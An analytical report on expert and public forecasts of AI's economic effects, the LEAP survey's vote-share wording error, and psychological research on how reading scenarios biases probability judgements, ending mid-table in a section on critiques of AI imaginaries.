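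Someone with consistent beliefs has an overall expectation that equals the average of their expectations in the separate scenarios, weighted by the probability of each one:

unconditional mean = P(slow) × mean if slow + P(moderate) × mean if moderate + P(rapid) × mean if rapid

For American economic growth from 2025 to 2029, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0 per cent a year with slow progress, 2.6 per cent with moderate progress and 3.3 per cent with rapid progress. Their average probabilities combine these as follows:

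(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 0.77 + 1.23 + 0.46 = 2.47

Their median unconditional forecast was very close, at 2.5 per cent. The sum also shows why a dramatic scenario can have little effect on an overall forecast. If the economists had expected 10 per cent growth in the rapid-progress scenario, the total would still have been only 3.4 per cent.

The close match is partly luck, because the formula holds for one person's means and the researchers reported medians for a group. The match is worse for unemployment in 2050. The economists' median forecasts were 5 per cent with slow progress and 6 per cent with moderate or rapid progress. The formula combines these to give 5.6 per cent, but their unconditional median was 5.0 per cent.

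A group's median forecasts may not fit the formula even when each member's forecasts do. Suppose three economists all expect growth of 2 per cent without rapid progress. Two of them give rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and expect growth of 3 per cent if it happens, so they each expect 2.1 per cent overall. The third gives it a 70 per cent chance and expects growth of 10 per cent if it happens, so expects 7.6 per cent overall. The group's median unconditional forecast is 2.1 per cent, but the formula gives 2.3 per cent when applied to the group's average probability of 30 per cent and its median conditional forecasts of 3 and 2 per cent.

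Using averages throughout doesn't solve the problem. The three economists' average unconditional forecast is 3.9 per cent, but applying the formula to their average answers gives 3.0 per cent. The results differ because the economist who gives rapid progress the highest probability also expects it to have the biggest effect.

Karger and colleagues used a looser test that does work for medians. It requires a person's unconditional forecast to lie between their lowest and highest conditional forecasts. They asked people who failed to review their forecasts, and dropped the forecasts of those who still failed. The main results for growth include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The rule is evidently not obvious to people who don't forecast for a living, so researchers who ask the public such questions can expect to discard many answers.

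### What economists expect if progress is rapid

If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent a year in 2045–49, compared with 2.5 per cent when no scenario is assumed. At that rate the American economy would be about a quarter larger in 2050 than at 2.5 per cent. The richest tenth of households would own 80 per cent of the country's wealth, up from 71 per cent in 2023. Labour-force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050.

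The economists expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in the same scenario, whereas some of the Boston stories had 40 per cent. The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so the fall in participation is a better guide to how many people AI would displace. With slow progress, participation would still drop to 59.2 per cent, largely because the population is ageing. The further 4.2-point drop with fast progress, applied to about 270 million people, comes to roughly 11 million workers, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million. They warn that worlds with fast and slow AI progress would differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't isolate AI's effect.

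These forecasts depend heavily on the extra weight given to older and American economists. Without it, the median forecasts for the rapid scenario are 58 per cent participation and 4.0 per cent growth, and participation falls by four points instead of seven. Both versions are well inside the economists' range of uncertainty, but reporting only the weighted participation figure of 55 per cent makes the estimate look much firmer than it is.

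That range is very wide. The median economist's forecast for growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 per cent, with a one-in-ten chance of being beyond either figure. When the researchers combined the economists' individual forecasts, they found a chance of about 14 per cent that participation would be below 45 per cent. Governments have most reason to fear participation that low, and preparing only for the median forecast would leave them unprepared for it.

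The employees of AI companies and the policy researchers, taken together, were more optimistic about growth, with a median of 5.3 per cent. But no group's median was close to the 30 per cent that some writers have predicted. In their written explanations, the economists cited electricity and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity, as well as shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire may also have encouraged caution by displaying a graph of past values beside each question. Growth has rarely left the range of 1 to 4 per cent, so a forecast of 15 per cent looks implausible next to such a graph.

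The timing of the questions makes the short-run results less useful. The vignettes describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and the participation forecast is for the start of 2030. Respondents were forecasting the effects of abilities that might not exist until eleven months later. The forecasts for 2050 don't have this problem.

The researchers also asked about six policies and found more disagreement over these than over the economy. The public's median forecasts were close to the economists', yet 57 per cent of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14 per cent of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72 per cent of them supported.

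### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Two economists who forecast different growth rates may disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what it will do to the economy. Cunningham (2025) concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread around their average.

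They fitted a curve to each economist's low, middle and high forecasts, and pooled the curves. They had asked for low and high forecasts only unconditionally and for rapid progress, so they treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. The variance then divides into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share for growth, 2045–49 | Share for participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
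| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economists disagree with one another far more about AI's economic effects than about how fast AI will progress.

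The economists disagree about AI, even though the share is only 0.3 per cent. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of about 17 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The share is small because it also depends on how much growth differs between the two scenarios. It equals the variance of the economists' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the gap in growth and divided by the total variance. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.08 for the probabilities and a gap of about 1.4 percentage points, which gives (0.08 × 1.4)², or about 0.013, out of a total variance of 4.7.

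The method can also attribute more of the variance to disagreement about the pace of AI than to disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues give an invented example with two forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent with it and 2 per cent without it. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent with it and 2.4 per cent without it. Disagreement about pace then accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about effects for 3 per cent. Among real economists, disagreement about effects accounted for more, because they don't expect very capable AI to change growth nearly as much as these forecasters do.

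The finding calls for some caution because, as Karger and colleagues point out, respondents could imagine different things when they read the rapid vignette. One person might picture highly capable software with clumsy robots, while another might picture software and robots that are both highly capable. If their growth forecasts differed for that reason, they would seem to disagree about economics. The researchers think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the vignettes mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

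Merging slow and moderate progress has a similar effect, since an economist who expects slow progress will forecast lower growth for the merged scenario than one who expects moderate progress. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in growth, which is more than the 0.3 per cent in the table but much less than 19.4 per cent.

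A bigger problem is that the vignettes stop in 2030, while the forecasts in the table are for about twenty years later. Two economists could agree that progress will be slow until 2030 but disagree about whether AI will overtake people in 2035 or never. The calculation counts all of that disagreement about AI as disagreement about economic effects. The survey therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that learning the state of AI at the end of 2030 would settle little of the economists' disagreement about 2050. To test Cunningham's claim properly, the researchers would need vignettes that describe AI in the same year as the forecast outcomes.

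### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked a different question about the three vignettes in another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people questions every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its aim as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI, and why. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

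In the first wave, the Institute asked panelists what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each vignette best matched AI progress. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress and 28 per cent for slow progress. When the Institute published the results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance. If it happens, she thinks 90 per cent of the panel will recognise it. If it doesn't, she thinks 15 per cent will choose "rapid" anyway, because people judge these things differently. She could reasonably give any of three answers:

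- The probability of rapid progress is 20 per cent.
- The average share of the panel that will choose "rapid" is (0.2 × 90) + (0.8 × 15) = 18 + 12 = 30 per cent.
- The single most likely share is 15 per cent, because she probably won't see rapid progress.

The best answer to LEAP's question depends on how the Institute scores it. A respondent should answer 30 per cent, the mean, if the penalty is the square of the error, and 15 per cent, the median, if it is the size of the error. LEAP uses squared errors, but a busy respondent is unlikely to work out which answer that favours.

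The probability and the average share are the same if the panelist expects everyone to choose correctly. With a 20 per cent chance of rapid progress, the average share is then (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 0) = 20 per cent. The two can also match if the mistakes cancel out. If 90 per cent of the panel would recognise rapid progress, 2.5 per cent would have to choose "rapid" wrongly in all other cases. Neither condition is likely to hold when the vignettes combine achievements as different as novels, dishwashers and cancer cures.

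### The criticism and the correction

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) brought the problem to light on the Effective Altruism Forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Bouchard pointed out that a panelist who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose a vignette gives the same answer as one who is 99 per cent sure. Similarly, expecting a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote is different from giving the candidate a 55 per cent chance of winning.

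Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's designers, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Murphy argued that although nobody can objectively check in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", the Institute can count the panel's votes and reward people who predicted them well. Murphy accepted a separate criticism, that the report should have described each figure as the chance that a vignette would be the *best match* of the three.

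The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found three different versions of the question in the report. The main text gave the chance of rapid progress, a footnote gave the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked for a percentage of panelists. If the researchers had mixed these up, respondents probably had too. At least one respondent, the forecaster David Mathers, realised that he had misunderstood the question after citing the results in an argument with Bouchard.

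The Institute changed the wording by early December 2025. The corrected version of *Introducing LEAP* says the average expert predicts that 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger told titotal that the point was useful but had no large effect on the report, which had five main findings supported by several kinds of evidence. That is fair for the report as a whole, but people tend to repeat numbers like a 23 per cent chance of prize-winning AI novelists by 2030 without the rest of the report.

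titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, together with a question that the Institute can score, such as the chance that each vignette will be the panel's most common choice. The Chicago survey, which was already under way, used only the second kind. It produces real probabilities, but these are still not quite the respondent's own view of AI. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" 90 per cent of the time if it happens and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. That person should give "rapid" a 36 per cent chance of winning the vote.

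The error may not have changed the numbers much. In February 2026, LEAP panelists answered a shortened version of the Chicago survey. The experts' median probability for rapid progress was 20 per cent, close to the earlier average vote share of 23 per cent. This is only a loose check, because the results are eight months apart and one is a median while the other is an average. Karger and colleagues compared the February answers with the lower ones from their own survey and saw early evidence that people were starting to expect faster progress. LEAP's own figures show little sign of that, and the difference between the two surveys could just as easily come from who was on each panel.

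### Whether "slow" was slow enough

Bouchard originally objected to the vignettes themselves. The lowest option was "slow", in which AI does half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots load dishwashers. Bouchard thought this was already close to artificial general intelligence, and would have made the lowest option a world in which AI more or less stagnates. Setting the lowest option this high may also suggest to respondents that they should expect at least this much progress.

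Murphy replied that every extra scenario makes the survey longer, and that tired respondents give worse answers. The designers had tried including a section on current abilities but left it out. They kept the list short for this question, while other LEAP questions covered a wider range. Because respondents choose the "best match", the slow vignette also covers anything slower, so a person who expected stagnation could still choose it. Murphy added that some panelists had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

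Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, also defended it by arguing that the average expert had given the slow vignette only 28 per cent, so most of them can't have thought it was an ambitious target. Bouchard answered that nobody can tell from one version of a question how much its wording influenced the answers. If 95 per cent had chosen "slow", the Institute's defenders could also have taken that as proof that respondents weren't influenced. Bouchard is right, and the way to measure the influence is to give half the panel a fourth vignette, in which AI stays as it is, and compare the two halves' answers.

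Events since then have been less kind to Bouchard's own forecast, which gave the abilities in the slow vignette a chance of well under one in a thousand by the end of 2030. Four years before that date, several of them have arrived:

| In the slow vignette for 2030 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | Out of date in mathematics, where AI has solved many well-known open problems |
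| AI does half of freelance software jobs that take 8 hours | Passed on METR's tests, though not on all real work |
| AI resolves most customer complaints | Depends on the company and the complaint |
| AI writes decent short stories and a song as good as a record label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting | A matter of taste |
| AI does hour-long errands as well as a competent assistant | Often able to, but less dependable |
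| No car can drive itself everywhere a person can | Still true |
| Robots slowly load dishwashers in some homes | The most doubtful line |
| Factory robots do precise, repetitive work, such as moving silicon wafers | Already routine before 2025 |

Mathematics is the clearest case. According to *Introducing LEAP*, only 23 per cent of the experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the benchmark's revised Tier 4, and Epoch, which runs it, declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

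The software line is harder to judge. If public models can complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, they should complete well over half of the eight-hour ones. But in many freelance jobs the client changes their mind and a computer can't check the result, and OpenAI's agents still need help with more than half of much shorter research tasks. Even by METR's figures, AI has not reached the moderate vignette, in which it does nearly all jobs that take up to five days.

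Under the instructions, an ability counts only if AI is about as dependable as a person, so reliability matters for the errands. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were consistently right on only 86 per cent of easy questions. A human assistant who booked the wrong flight on one trip in seven would be considered too unreliable for the job.

Bouchard's objection is strongest for household robots. Bouchard noted in December 2025 that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. The dishwasher robot in the vignette is less capable, so the two aren't directly comparable, but it still has to work in a real kitchen. Kelly and colleagues' test also gives reason for doubt, because visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and the robot has to see well enough to handle wine glasses.

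The slow vignette therefore sets the level of some abilities too low and perhaps that of others too high. A panelist who thinks that AI will stop improving tomorrow would have to choose a world in which AI rarely solves hard problems, although it solved dozens of them this year. A panelist who expects AI to be superb at mathematics but robots to be useless has no option that fits well. Asking about each ability separately would fix this, but the survey would no longer produce the single overall number that made the result so easy to quote.

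A fixed panel can at least show how opinions change. Sarma and colleagues think questioning the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP first did this in its eighth wave, when it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If the Institute also repeats the vignette question, keeping the old wording would preserve the comparison, but "slow progress" no longer means what it did in 2025. If it updates the vignette, the new answers would not be comparable with the earlier ones. The best solution is probably to give each version to a random half of the panel, which would also test the framing effect that Bouchard suspected. Murphy said in 2025 that LEAP was including experiments on framing and would publish more about them.

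## How reading or writing a scenario changes judgement

Bouchard's suspicion that the LEAP vignettes influenced the answers has some support in psychology. In experiments since the 1970s, people have often judged an event more likely after imagining it, and have rated an outcome combined with a plausible cause as more likely than the outcome alone. Tests of full scenario exercises have had more mixed results.

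### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although imagining a result provides no evidence of how people will vote.

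In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match, but the two groups predicted similar season records. One possible reason is that an invitation is a single event that is easy to picture, while a season's record combines the results of many games. If so, a vignette might change an expert's answer about whether there will be an AI jobs crisis more than it changes their forecast of the unemployment rate.

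Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. In earlier studies, people had explained a hypothetical event, and researchers thought that working out the causes made it seem more likely. But Carroll's students who both imagined and explained the event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. Reading a vignette may therefore influence people about as much as writing one, though a short classroom task is weak evidence about someone who spends two days on a story.

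### Why a detailed story seems likelier

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called judgements that break this rule the conjunction fallacy. They asked 245 students in Canada about disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2 per cent. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood, and their estimates averaged 3.1 per cent.

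The researchers also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average chance of 0.14 per cent that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave 0.47 per cent for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate but more than tripled it.

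Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Readers of a scenario also usually see only one version, in which the ending comes with its causes attached. Training in statistics may not help much. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, statistically trained people who saw only one version did about as badly as beginners, and they did better only when the comparison was obvious.

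One explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is if they assume its cause has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1 per cent chance, and thinks a suspension would follow an invasion 40 per cent of the time. The chance of both is 0.4 per cent, but the 40 per cent comes to mind more easily and can raise the forecaster's estimate.

The two groups' estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't establish which one was wrong. Forecasters who saw only the suspension may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland. A vignette that raises a forecast may therefore be correcting an oversight.

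A causal link between events has a strong effect of its own on how probable they seem together. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the man over 55 was instead a second, unrelated person, the error rate fell to 29 per cent. Scenario writers try to connect events so that each one leads naturally to the next, and the better they do this, the more readers may overestimate the chance of the whole story.

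Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps gives a better estimate of how likely the whole story is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
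|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an ending because the story leading to it is unlikely. Suppose a plan for keeping an AI system under control has ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing. The plan then has a 40 per cent chance of failing somewhere. An official who reads a story about the sixth step going wrong would be mistaken to conclude that the plan is safe because that particular failure is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned about this. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

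### Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined various futures for the Japanese economy and ways Canada might break up. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, according to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006). Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

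LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* reports that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and grew as the scenarios became more detailed. It was also larger for experts on the subject than for other well-informed people. Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes generally forecast better, but the exercise distorted their probabilities more. Organisers of AI workshops often look for open-minded specialists, who on this evidence would be especially vulnerable to this distortion.

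Making the total come to 100 per cent does not fully solve the problem. Here is an invented example in which an expert's probabilities rise to a total of 158, and a researcher then scales them back down:

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise | After scaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 75% | 47% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 50% | 32% |
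| Canada breaks into several countries | 10% | 33% | 21% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The final column adds up correctly, but the chance that Canada stays together has fallen from 70 to 47 per cent, even though the expert has only imagined scenarios. According to LeCompte, something similar happened when Tetlock showed the experts their errors. Hedgehogs mostly returned to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

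The exercise also seems to have made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte describes the evidence for this as limited, and the result depends partly on which events the experts were asked about, such as the breakup of Canada, which hasn't happened. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will usually reduce accuracy in a quiet period, but could improve it in a turbulent one.

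Forecasters have sometimes expected too little change from AI, as most of the LEAP experts did with the FrontierMath benchmark. Imagining rapid progress might have improved their forecasts for mathematics. But it would probably also have raised their forecasts for household robots, and there is much less reason to think those were too low.

### Confidence after one scenario or several

People tend to be overconfident when they forecast, giving ranges that are too narrow. Scenario planners often claim that considering several futures corrects this. In 1993 Schoemaker, a leading researcher on scenario planning, published two experiments on how scenarios affect people's ranges and two on whether their beliefs are consistent. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) says the subjects were MBA students who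 forecast things such as profit margins or market share, on issues they had chosen themselves. Their ranges became wider after they used scenarios.

Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. A good story makes an unlikely outcome feel more likely, so people widen a range that was too narrow. But the two biases may not cancel out exactly. Tetlock's experts went too far, because their probabilities added up to 158 per cent.

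Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seemed to find the opposite. Their 186 subjects read no scenarios, one or two, then made forecasts for the next fifty years. The forecasts included Chicago's murder rate and the world's population, according to Phadnis and colleagues. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

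Kuhn and Sniezek compared people who read scenarios with people who didn't, while Schoemaker compared the same people before and after, with no control group. Some of Schoemaker's students might have widened their ranges on a second attempt anyway. They also knew more about the subjects they were judging than the psychology undergraduates in Kuhn and Sniezek's study knew about the murder rate in 2046.

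The most important difference may be what the researchers measured. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek found a rise in how confident people said they were. Width and confidence can increase together. Someone who first expects human-level AI between 2035 and 2045, then reads two scenarios and widens the range to 2030–2070, may well feel surer of the second answer because it covers more possibilities. Kuhn and Sniezek treated uncertainty separately from confidence, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to.

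Showing people opposing scenarios can also have the side effect of making their forecasts more extreme. In the experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made forecasts based on one scenario, and some had also seen a scenario with the opposite view of the future. Those who had seen both made forecasts that went further in the direction of the scenario they were based on, and were more confident in them.

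This matters for conditional forecasts, where the answer for one scenario shouldn't depend on which others the respondent has read. The economists in the Chicago Fed survey read all three vignettes, so part of the gap between their growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress could be a contrast effect. An economist who had read only the rapid vignette might have forecast slightly lower growth.

### Experts judging real investments

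Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people advising about real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which invited company executives, government planners and others who knew about moving freight. In the first two workshops, the experts first said online whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, and how sure they were. The investments had to serve the region for 30 years.

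The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the types of organisation in each group. The experts read their scenario, watched a video about it and discussed it in groups. Each then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. They answered the original questions again, heard from the groups with other scenarios, and then answered a third time.

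By the end, many individual answers had changed, but overall confidence was almost the same. Looking only at overall confidence would therefore have hidden the workshops' effect. In the first workshop, 55 per cent of the answers changed, yet the experts were "highly certain" of 157 answers out of 343, compared with 158 before. In the second, 69 per cent changed, and average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent.

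The changes made after reading a single scenario tended to follow that scenario. These are the results from the second workshop, which took place at a port:

| How the group rated the investment in its scenario | Answers that changed | Share that became more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither useful nor wasteful | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

The question was still about what the port should actually do, and a scenario assigned at random is no evidence about which future is coming. So two experts with the same opinions could have given the port different advice because they had read different scenarios. But the scenarios may also have taught them something. An expert who had never considered a boom in coastal shipping, for example, might have discovered a use for a terminal that would be valuable in several futures. To tell whether the experts were learning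 from the scenario or treating it as evidence, the researchers could have asked them how probable it was before and after they read it. If the probability rose, they were probably treating it as evidence.

The study had no control group because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so it is unknown how many answers would have changed without any scenario. An expert's own points and vetoes also counted towards the group's rating, which makes some agreement between the rating and that expert's later answers almost inevitable.

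Experts were less likely to change answers they had first given with the highest level of certainty. In each workshop, about 36 per cent of these answers changed after one scenario, compared with 56 per cent of all answers in one workshop and 71 per cent in the other. The difference is partly due to how the researchers measured change, since a person who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become any more favourable.

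In the third workshop, which was about flexibility, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. The strategies ranged from paying for specific projects now to setting money aside and deciding later. After the experts had considered several scenarios, the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent of their choices, and the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

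This is the most encouraging result for people who use scenarios in policy, because keeping options open is a sensible response to an uncertain future. However, the wording of the questionnaire highlighted how flexible each strategy was, and some experts may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical tests also treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although each expert supplied 13 of them. The result is therefore less certain than the tests suggest.

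### How far the findings apply to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. The basic effects probably apply to AI scenarios too, because they appeared across topics as different as elections, floods and diplomacy, and among professionals as well as students. It is much harder to predict how large the effects would be for AI.

AI scenarios are usually far longer than the single sentences Tversky and Kahneman used. Going by Tetlock's results, the extra detail should make the effect stronger. But many AI experts have been reading such stories for years, so another one may not make the events any easier for them to imagine. In that case, a workshop scenario would barely change their answers, even if earlier stories had influenced them a great deal. A member of the public or a minister who is new to the subject could react much more strongly.

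The best test would randomly assign people to read "Plateau", "Take-off" or no story, then ask them all for the same forecasts and policy views. Suppose experts' probabilities for some event have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a story shifts the average by 5 points. Researchers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. That is 750 in total, more than twice as many experts as LEAP started with.

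Asking everyone the same questions before and after the scenario would let researchers compare changes in their answers. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 100 people per group would be enough. Researchers should also repeat the questions a month later, because an effect that disappears within a week matters much less for policy than one that lasts.

### Safeguards for workshops and surveys

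Training can help people use scenarios without being misled by them. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider more possible futures without predicting too much change or giving probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

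Over the first year, forecasters with scenario training were slightly more accurate than those with no training, and those with probability training were slightly more accurate still. The researchers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

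Mellers and colleagues did not test the warnings separately from the advice to imagine more futures, so either could have produced the improvement. The questions were open for only about three months on average, so the forecasters learned the outcomes much sooner than anyone forecasting the state of AI in 2030 will.

The simplest safeguard is to ask for forecasts both before and after people read a scenario. Phadnis and colleagues did this, so they could see which way their experts had moved. The Chicago survey asked for unconditional forecasts only after respondents had read the vignettes, so nobody can tell whether the vignettes affected those forecasts. Where possible, some people should answer twice without reading a scenario, to show how much answers change anyway.

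Organisers should also randomise the order of the vignettes and give some respondents only one. Random order stops the same vignette from always coming first, but it can't remove a contrast effect among respondents who see them all. Organisers can check for that effect by comparing these respondents' answers with those of respondents who saw only one.

Probabilities should add up to 100 per cent, and it is better to ask for them in a way that ensures this than to scale them afterwards. An organiser could first ask for the chance that AI progress will have stalled by 2030. If an expert says 30 per cent, the organiser then asks the expert to divide that 30 between a shortage of data, a collapse in investment, new laws and any other cause. An expert who judged the three named causes separately might have given them 20, 15 and 15 per cent, which comes to 50 even without any other cause. The "any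 other cause" option is important because no list of causes is complete.

Small changes in wording can also reduce the conjunction fallacy. In another version of the heart attack problem, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack, and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. Tversky and Kahneman found that the share who gave the second group a higher figure depended on how they asked:

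| Wording | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

For a scenario, this would mean asking about each main event separately before asking about the whole story, and asking in how many of 100 possible futures it happens. The improvement may be smaller than it was for heart attacks, because 100 versions of 2030 are harder to imagine than 100 men in a survey. The researchers also found that in some problems the error persisted despite most of their attempts to correct it.

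Scenarios can also help when people look back. In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock recommended imagining other ways history could have gone to counter hindsight bias, the tendency to forget how uncertain one was before an event. LeCompte reports that exercises about actual past conditions moved experts' memories of their old forecasts partway back to what they had actually said. But when experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100 per cent. A written record of the original forecasts would be more reliable for anyone planning to review today's AI scenarios in 2030.

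## Criticisms that scenarios carry assumptions about ideology and power

If a scenario can shift an expert's judgement, it matters who chose it and what they assumed. Selin, who studies scenario planning, wrote in 2006 that scenario writers aim to be objective, but that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". Barnett and colleagues quote this line in their review of computing research.

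The British team turned only five of its 15,625 possible profiles into stories. That choice is political because officials tend to prepare for the futures they have read about. A department that reads about automated cyberattacks will probably ask for better cyber security, while one that reads about accountants losing their jobs will probably ask for retraining.

Critics of AI futures say that writers treat technical progress as inevitable, leave the decisions to a few companies and governments, rely on doubtful premises about intelligence and catastrophe, and assume that society stays the same while the technology changes. Most of these critics studied essays, manifestos and academic papers, so their findings may not all apply to scenario sets.

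### Progress as inevitable

Many critics use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, which comes from the sociology of science. Jasanoff defined such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to deliver. In the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, for example, the government promoted nuclear power as part of a better world.

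A scenario differs from an imaginary because its writers present it as one possibility among several. But they can build an imaginary into a whole set of scenarios without noticing, for instance by varying who develops superhuman AI but not whether anyone does.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the imaginaries of three camps in the debate about AI risk, using one manifesto-like text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns of human extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies harms that AI already causes. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text: what the future looks like, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of science, and how far people can change its course.

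| Text | Future with AI | Who should act | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
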